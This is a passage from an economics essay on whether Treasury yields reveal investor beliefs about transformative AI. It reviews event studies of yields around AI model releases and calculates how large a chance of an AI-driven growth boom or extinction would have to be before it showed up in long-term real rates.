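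*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) estimates how yields changed day by day around the release of closed AI models. The thirty-year Treasury yield was already 12.2 basis points lower the day before a release and 17.6 basis points lower fifteen trading days after it, so about 70% of the fall came before the public could use the model.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because 38 months contain only about 13 non-overlapping windows of 61 trading days. Yields fell steeply in November and December 2023 as investors began to expect the Fed to cut rates, and three of that year's six release dates were between 3 November and 6 December. GPT-4 and the first version of Anthropic's Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in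 turn. The fall in yields around good-news releases never became a rise, but it lost statistical significance when certain pairs or triples were left out.

They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. In another check, they drew their random dates from the calendars of Fed meetings, technology conferences, economic reports and Treasury auctions, in case AI companies tend to release models near such events. The fall in yields around good-news releases stayed significant at long maturities each time. Yields also fell around these releases in all three parts of the sample, while the result for bad-news releases varied a lot. A single coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain everything. However, these controls would miss some changes in expected Fed policy, such as those that follow a speech.

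Oddly, neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the AI companies, moved unusually over the whole window. Shareholders may have already expected the new models, though bond investors could have too. A release might also be good news about AI without changing how many chips people will buy.

Another puzzle is that yields fell on average over three years of releases. If investors had learned from early releases, later ones should have disappointed them about as often as they pleasantly surprised them. Either part of the average fall is luck, or AI kept surprising bond investors in the same direction, which would be evidence against the premise that bond prices reflect what people know about AI.

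### Open and closed models

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main list are closed-weight, which means the developer keeps the model's internal numbers secret and customers can use it only through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren added open-weight models, mostly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones between November 2022 and August 2025.

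Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The rise around open releases is less certain on its own, and in some of Björkegren's checks it was hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend in yields. If his fifteen-day estimates are right, the average release, counting open and closed together, lowered the thirty-year yield by less than 3 basis points, and AI releases would have had little cumulative effect.

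Björkegren offers several possible explanations. Open models might lead many more firms to invest in AI, and their borrowing would raise yields. Investors might also expect the two kinds of progress to affect growth or the risk of catastrophe differently. He also allows that the dates may coincide with unrelated market movements, though these would have to go in opposite directions for the two groups.

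He found that the reaction of yields did not consistently depend on how good the model was, how far it lagged behind the best one, whether an open model came from China, or whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later. That last distinction did matter in Andrews and Farboodi's results. His sample mixes open and closed models, and if they have opposite effects, these could cancel out when releases are split by the direction the date moved. Among closed models alone, good-news releases did seem to lower yields more, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

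The two studies use different release dates for some models. Björkegren dates Google's Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024, and Andrews and Farboodi date it to 30 January 2025, so the fifteen-day windows around those dates don't overlap. For xAI's Grok 1.5, the dates are 28 March and 15 May 2024. Companies often announce a model, give it to a few users and open it to everyone on different days, so researchers have to choose which date to use. In a sample this small, a few of those choices can change the result.

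Looking only at release days avoids the problem of drift. PIMCO studied the forward real rate for the five years that start five years from now. It added up the rate's changes on 43 days since January 2023 when one of five AI companies released a significant model. The rate fell by about 100 basis points on those days, although it rose by about 100 over the whole period. If the rate typically moves 6 points a day, its changes on 43 randomly chosen days would usually add up to a rise or fall of about 39 points. A fall of 100 is therefore unlikely to be chance, unless the choice of days favoured a fall.

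### From basis points to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi found that forward real rates for years 11 to 20 fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other dates. Under the Euler equation with γ = 2, this is equivalent to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance).

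More uncertainty about long-run growth could also lower yields. An error in the growth rate compounds over time, so uncertainty would lower the rate for year 20 by more than the rate for year 11. But the two rates fell by about the same amount, so Andrews and Farboodi concluded that uncertainty played very little role.

Each of these changes is small, but over the 30 releases in the sample they would add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected annual growth, or of 2.93 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. Since a probability can't go below zero, investors in November 2022 would have had to think the yearly chance of an extreme outcome was at least 2.9%, or about 59% over thirty years. That alone would have added almost 3 points to real yields, when the implied real rate for years 11 to 30 was only 1.8%. The growth figure is also hard to believe, since someone who had expected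 1.8% growth would now expect about 0.3%.

Double counting probably explains part of these implausible totals. This calculation uses simple averages instead of the regression, so it counts a fall in yields in mid-November 2025 towards four releases. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and treat them as a reason to look for other explanations.

Comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS can also test whether a lower chance of extreme outcomes explains all the changes in yields. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should move their prices by the same proportion. But the price of long-term ordinary Treasuries rose relative to TIPS, so something else must have changed as well. Expected inflation is the obvious candidate. Lower expected inflation could account for the whole change in relative prices, so a lower chance of extreme outcomes could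 still explain the fall in real yields.

Farboodi told MIT Sloan that it was unclear why investors expected less consumption growth, but that "the market identifies some risk", and mentioned that people expect AI to disrupt the labour market. The simple model does not allow for some people becoming worse off while the economy grows, but Maresca's and Caballero's models do. In both, good news about AI can therefore lower yields while expected growth rises.

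None of these theories explains why yields didn't rise around the 13 bad-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the good-news ones. But that probability has been above 95% since autumn 2023, so nearly all of the difference comes from a few releases in 2022 and 2023.

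### Safer government debt

Good news about growth could also lower Treasury yields by making the government a safer borrower. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig start from the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Revenue responds more because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while the cost of Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65. Faster growth therefore improves the government's finances, so the value of a Treasury bond depends partly on productivity.

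Kung and Paron estimate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year would lower yields by about 70 basis points, because it would raise the value of the government's future surpluses by $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of what the debt is worth. With half a point of extra growth a year, the gain would be $6.5 trillion, and the debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

If these figures are right, a slight increase in optimism about growth is enough to explain the event studies. Kung and Paron cite an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's results, in which the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points around 17 releases. That fall would require investors to raise their forecast of yearly growth by only about 0.013 points per release.

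The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Real interest rates rise one for one with productivity growth in the long run, as the Euler equation predicts for γ = 1. If they did not rise, the gain from 0.1 points of extra growth would be $2.5 trillion.
- After 2055, surpluses stay at the same share of GDP as they would without the extra growth. Kung and Paron choose that share so that the total matches the market value of the debt, so they can't say whether the debt is fairly priced today.
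- Congress doesn't give the money away. It used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years, partly through the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

AI may also create new costs for the government. A working paper by economists at Brookings and the Fed, reported in *Fortune* (Bove, 2026), estimates that AI could reduce American deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could cancel more than half of that reduction.

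Kung and Paron also give inconsistent figures. For the same 0.1 points of growth, they put the effect at 70 basis points in their main text and 101 in the notes. They put the response of tax revenue to GDP at 1.07 in one place and 1.53 in another.

Some evidence suggests that bond investors pay attention to fiscal news. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) describes Treasuries selling off after bad news about the government's finances, and argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for Treasuries' safety. The evidence from AI releases is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default. Corporate bond yields also fell around good-news releases, and the gap between corporate and Treasury yields did not widen, as it might have if the government alone had become safer. But good AI news could make companies safer too, which would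 hide the effect.

The price of default insurance is also a weaker test than it seems, because Kung and Paron don't expect the effect to work mainly through default. They attribute about 39 points of a 101-basis-point fall to lower expected inflation, 44 to a smaller term premium and 17 to a higher convenience yield. Lower expected inflation doesn't affect TIPS yields, so these should fall about 60% as much as ordinary yields. Björkegren's estimates for thirty-year bonds are close to this, with falls of 7 to 10 basis points for TIPS and 13 to 18 for ordinary Treasuries. PIMCO's estimate that the term premium accounts for about half of the fall in long-term yields also fits Kung and Paron's breakdown. But the numbers would be much the same if investors expected AI to lower inflation and wanted more safe assets because they feared for their jobs.

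### Did investors expect more growth or less?

The table compares four explanations of why good news about AI would lower Treasury yields.

| Explanation | What good AI news does | Change in expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares in the gains and losses (Andrews and Farboodi's simple model) | People expect to consume less, or think extreme outcomes less likely | Down by up to 0.049 points a year per release |
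| Workers lose while owners gain (Maresca) | The savers who price bonds expect to be poorer | Up |
| The rich save more (Caballero) | More savings go into safe assets | Up |
| The government becomes a safer borrower (Kung and Paron) | Investors expect smaller deficits | Up by about 0.013 points a year per release |

Since all four predict lower yields, the event studies can't show whether investors became more or less optimistic about growth. Growth forecasts from just before and just after each release would help, but most surveys of forecasters are too infrequent to isolate the effect of a single release.

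In all four, investors changed how much they would pay for long-term government bonds because a company released an AI model. Andrews and Farboodi conclude from this that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. This is reasonable if the simple model is right, because that model implies large changes in growth or extinction risk. The conclusion doesn't follow if the fiscal explanation is right, because an investor who expects AI to be only a useful office tool might easily raise a growth forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point.

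An event study also can't show how much growth investors already expected from AI before the first release. If the ten-year real yield falls from 2.0% to 1.9%, the 2.0% could have included a lot of that growth or none.

### Yields since 2025

Andrews and Farboodi's sample ends in December 2025, and the ten-year real yield rose by about a percentage point over the following year. If AI releases still lower yields, something else must have raised them by more. In a separate event study, Christensen and Rudebusch found that none of the three kinds of news they examined (AI, fiscal and monetary policy) explains why the natural rate has risen since the pandemic, although the earlier fall in yields took place around the Fed's meetings.

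The effect of a release may also have changed since 2025, because AI companies and their suppliers now borrow far more. The Dallas Fed (2026) reported in February that Wall Street expected companies with good credit ratings to issue around $300 billion of AI-related bonds that year. Much of this debt is very long-term, so it could add as much interest-rate risk to the market as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, or about an eighth of what the Treasury adds. In August, bond managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) thought corporate borrowing was pushing up long-term yields, though one doubted the corporate market was deep enough to draw investors away from Treasuries on a large scale.

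An impressive new model might now lead investors to expect more data centres and more bonds to pay for them, which would raise yields. The AMRO economists' results for bond announcements suggest that AI news can already move yields in either direction, depending on the news. Repeating Andrews and Farboodi's study on the 2026 model releases would give better evidence of which effect is larger than the single week of the November sell-off does, and the sign of the result could well differ from theirs.

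## How strongly would markets have to expect transformative AI for rates to show it?

If the basic model is right, investors who expect explosive growth or extinction save less, which pushes up real interest rates. If they were certain of a boom, the effect on yields would be obvious. If they thought a boom had a 20% chance, the effect would be much smaller than most people would guess, because a bond's price is an average over all the futures its buyers think possible.

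### A one-in-five chance

If consumption grows by 2% a year, or 1.98% compounded continuously, the benchmark values of Chow and colleagues (γ = 1 and ρ = 1%) imply a yield of 2.98%. A bond that pays $1 of today's purchasing power in thirty years then costs 41 cents.

Now suppose buyers know that transformative AI will arrive in exactly ten years, and that consumption will grow by 30% a year from then on. When the bond pays out, they will be about 230 times as rich as today, so an extra dollar will hardly matter to them. They will pay only 0.3 cents for the bond, a yield of about 19%.

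If buyers give this boom a 20% chance and otherwise expect 2% growth, the bond costs 0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 33 cents. Its yield is then 3.7%, only 0.7 points higher than without AI. Averaging the two yields instead of the two prices would give 6.2%, making the rise look more than four times as large as it is.

When a dollar is worth almost nothing in the boom, a probability p of the boom simply removes the fraction p from the bond's price. The yield on a T-year bond then rises by about

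−ln(1 − p) / T

For a thirty-year bond, the yield rises by 0.7 points at p = 20% and 2.3 points at p = 50%. The formula includes neither the growth rate nor γ. Doubling γ to 2 in the example changes the rise by less than 0.01 points, and an investor who expected 300% growth instead of 30% would pay almost the same price. The chance that nothing unusual happens holds the yield down, because the bond is still worth having in that case. Even if investors were 90% sure of the boom, the yield would rise by only about 7.5 points, less than half as much as if they were certain.

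### The signal against the noise

It is hard to know what today's yield would be if investors expected nothing from AI. The error bands on the natural rate roughly measure this uncertainty. They are ±1.7 percentage points in Roussellet's real-time estimate for Liberty Street Economics and ±3.1 in Holston and colleagues' model. These bands leave out errors in the term premium, so the true uncertainty about a long yield is probably larger.

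The table shows how much the yield would rise under several beliefs, and how likely investors would have to think each outcome is for the rise to exceed each band. The ten-year bond figures assume the boom starts in year five.

| Bond and expected outcome | Rise at 20% chance (points) | Rise at 50% chance (points) | Rise if certain (points) | Chance needed to exceed ±1.7 | Chance needed to exceed ±3.1 |
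|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year, 30% growth from year 10 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 16.2 | 40% | 61% |
| Thirty-year, 10% growth from year 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 51% | 78% |
| Thirty-year, 5% growth from year 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 91% | Never |
| Ten-year, 30% growth from year 5 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 12.1 | 22% | 38% |
| Ten-year, 10% growth from year 5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 50% | 85% |
| Ten-year, 5% growth from year 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Never | Never |
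| Thirty-year, extinction before it matures | 0.7 | 2.3 | No limit | 40% | 61% |
| Ten-year, extinction before it matures | 2.2 | 6.9 | No limit | 16% | 27% |

The ten-year yield responds more than longer-term yields to anything that happens within ten years, because the same loss of value is spread over fewer years. If investors saw a one-in-four chance of 30% growth by 2032, they would push the ten-year yield outside Roussellet's band. That fits Halperin's view that real rates are most useful as evidence against very short timelines.

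A boom of 5% growth would be very hard to detect in yields. A 20% chance of it adds 0.3 percentage points to either yield, while Roussellet estimates that investors know even the current growth trend only to within ±0.8 points.

The extinction rows depend on the total probability over the bond's life. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 3% over thirty years and raises yields by 0.1 percentage points at every maturity. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 26% and raises yields by one percentage point, which is still inside both bands. Investors would have to expect a risk of 1.7% a year to push yields outside Roussellet's band.

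Ordinary causes can easily move rates by the same amount. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) cites Laubach's estimate that each percentage-point increase in the projected deficit-to-GDP ratio raises long-term real rates by about 0.25 points. On that estimate, a 20% chance of explosive growth raises rates as much as an extra 3% of GDP in expected deficits.

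### Current forecasts

Whether investors could plausibly hold beliefs strong enough to show up in rates depends on what informed people now expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, along with AI specialists and accurate forecasters, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that by 2030 AI would be progressing rapidly, meaning that it outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive. In that scenario, the median economist forecast annual economic growth of only 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%.

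In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), run in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. The survey defined AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI does arrive, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance before 2040 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% gives roughly 20% before 2040, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply, but the error is small compared with the others here. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave similar answers.

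If bond investors held these beliefs, the thirty-year real yield would rise by the amounts below. The calculation spreads the arrival dates evenly between the survey's points and has growth speed up on the day of arrival.

| Belief | Growth after arrival | Rise in the thirty-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 3.5% | 0.15 |
| Economists' 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 7% | 0.35 |
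| Experts' AGI dates | 5% | 0.6 |
| Experts' AGI dates | 10% | 1.2 |
| Experts' AGI dates | 30% | 1.8 |

The surveys therefore imply anything from a rise in rates too small to detect to one that just exceeds Roussellet's band. Most of this range comes from differences in the growth forecast. The economists expect extremely capable AI but a growth rate the United States last sustained in the 1990s, and several of them attributed this to slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips.

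Uncertainty about growth makes the rise in the yield even smaller. If the rapid scenario were equally likely to bring growth of 1%, 3.5% or 7%, the yield would rise by 0.12 percentage points instead of 0.15, because the bond is most valuable if growth is low. The economists' ordinary forecast has a larger effect on the yield than the rapid scenario. They expect growth of 2.5% a year, while most official and private forecasts are closer to 2%. Half a point of extra growth for thirty years would add about half a point to the yield.

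The same panel forecast AI's impact by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would at least match agriculture in importance, and superforecasters gave about 31%. If every such outcome meant 30% growth from 2040, the experts' figure would add 1.4 percentage points to the yield. But the scale ranks effects on society, and agriculture changed nearly everything without making growth fast.

These forecasts may already be too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. The evaluator METR measured a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Judging by their spending, AI companies also seem more optimistic than the economists said they were. Wachter and Wachter (2026), cited by Andrews and Farboodi, calculate that investment on this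 scale makes sense only if the companies expect fast GDP growth, though their estimate has a wide margin of error.

### From a yield to a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predict the same observation. If the observation is five times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, someone who had thought the two equally likely should now consider the second five times as likely.

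Take the first hypothesis to be that investors give a 50% chance to 30% growth starting in ten years, which adds 2.3 points to the thirty-year yield. The second is that they expect nothing unusual from AI. The thirty-year real yield was about 3% in August 2026. As a guess at its level without AI, start from the St. Louis Fed's average natural rate of 1.43% and add one point for the term and liquidity premiums, which gives about 2.4%. The yield is then 0.6 points higher than expected. If errors follow a bell curve with Roussellet's band, their standard deviation σ is 0.87 points, and

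likelihood ratio = e^(−(0.6 − 2.3)² / 2σ²) / e^(−0.6² / 2σ²) ≈ 0.19

The yield is about five times as probable if investors expect nothing unusual as it is if they strongly expect a boom. That is real evidence against a strong expectation, though hardly decisive. If investors see a 20% chance of a boom, which predicts a rise of 0.7 points, the yield is about 1.25 times as probable as it is if they expect nothing unusual.

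But this assumes that expecting a boom raises yields. In some of the models described earlier, such as Maresca (2026), it lowers them slightly. Suppose the fall would be half a percentage point. The first hypothesis then predicts either a large rise or a small fall, depending on the model, and the likelihood ratio is the average of the two models' ratios, weighted by one's confidence in each.

| Probability that an expected boom raises yields | Likelihood ratio, Roussellet's band | Likelihood ratio, Holston and colleagues' band |
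|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.72 |

A ratio of one would mean no evidence either way. Someone who started at even odds and fully trusted the basic model would now put 16% on the first hypothesis. With 70% trust they would put 23% on it, and with Holston and colleagues' wider band about 40%. The bond market provides very little evidence a third of the way down the table.

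The choice of premium matters even more than the sign. If I had assumed no premiums, the yield would be 1.6 percentage points above its expected level, and the first ratio would be about 4 in favour of the boom. Each extra point of assumed premium divides that ratio by about 20, so an error of 0.4 points, the gap between the two Federal Reserve estimates of the term premium, would change it by a factor of more than three.

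Models that predict larger effects on rates are easier to test. If Maresca's 2025 model of a race for wealth were right and investors shared the forecasts he used, one-year real rates should already be at least about 10%. They are nowhere near that, so either investors don't share those forecasts or the race isn't happening.

### Forward rates and the slope

A thirty-year yield averages over years when AI might have no effect and years when it might transform the economy. Forward rates separate these periods. The table shows how three beliefs about AI would affect forward rates.

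| Belief | Ten-year yield (points) | Forward rate, years 11–20 (points) | Forward rate, years 21–30 (points) | Thirty-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 30% growth from year 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Experts' AGI dates, 30% growth | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Extinction risk of 1% a year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the forward rate jumps and then almost returns to normal, even though the boom is assumed to continue. By year 20 the bond is worth almost nothing if the boom happens, so the rate for later years mostly reflects futures without a boom. An analyst who looked only at the most distant rates would miss a boom that investors expected on a particular date. When the possible arrival dates are spread out, as in the experts' forecasts, the effect grows with maturity instead.

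The drawback of using distant forward rates is that they also contain premiums. In *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Sophia Cho and John C. Williams found that the forward TIPS yield for the five years starting five years ahead had essentially no power to predict the real policy rate three years later. That yield rose by 1.5 points between the third quarter of 2018 and the first quarter of 2025, while the median estimate from six models that strip out premiums rose by 0.5 points. If the median is right, about one point of the rise did not reflect higher expected rates, and that is as much as a 1% yearly risk of extinction would add. But the models are a weak guide, because their individual estimates ranged from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 1.8.

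The slope, or the gap between yields at different maturities, is also useful because it cancels out anything that raises all yields equally, including a general rise in the natural rate. If investors accepted the experts' dates and expected 30% growth, the implied rate for years 11 to 30 would rise by 1.2 points more than the ten-year yield. In May 2026 that rate was about 1.0 points above the ten-year yield. The gap was 1.1 points in August 2021, before most investors had thought about AI at all, and 0.1 in October 2023. I take this as only weak evidence against the strongest beliefs in the table, because Fed policy was very loose in 2021 and tight in 2023, and both distort the ten-year yield. Comparing years 11–20 with years 21–30 would avoid much of this distortion, but it would rely entirely on long bonds and their premiums.

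Asking people directly what short rates they expect could in principle reveal more than either. A 20% chance of a boom in ten years raises the *average* short rate that investors expect in the 2040s by nearly 5 points, because the average counts the 27% rate in the boom at its full 20% weight. It raises the thirty-year yield by only 0.7 points. But survey respondents tend to give the rate they think most likely, so a 20% chance of a boom may not change their answers.

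### Changes over short windows

Event studies can detect much smaller changes in belief than studies of the level of yields can. If investors raise their probability of a boom from 20% to 21%, the thirty-year yield rises by about 4 basis points, which should be detectable if similar changes occur on many dates.

Christensen and Rudebusch took four daily estimates of the natural rate, derived from bond prices, and added up their changes over three-day windows around 26 dates when AI companies released major models. All four estimates fell, by a total of 23 to 35 basis points each. If such an estimate typically moves 3 basis points a day, random movements over about 75 days would usually add up to a rise or fall of around 26 basis points, so the observed falls are not far outside what chance would produce. The four estimates also share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence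 than it seems.

In the basic model, a fall of 30 basis points in the short rate expected five to ten years ahead would mean that investors had lowered their estimate of the chance of a boom or extinction in those five years by about 1.5 percentage points. Their beliefs could change that much over three years of AI model releases without anyone noticing it in the level of yields.
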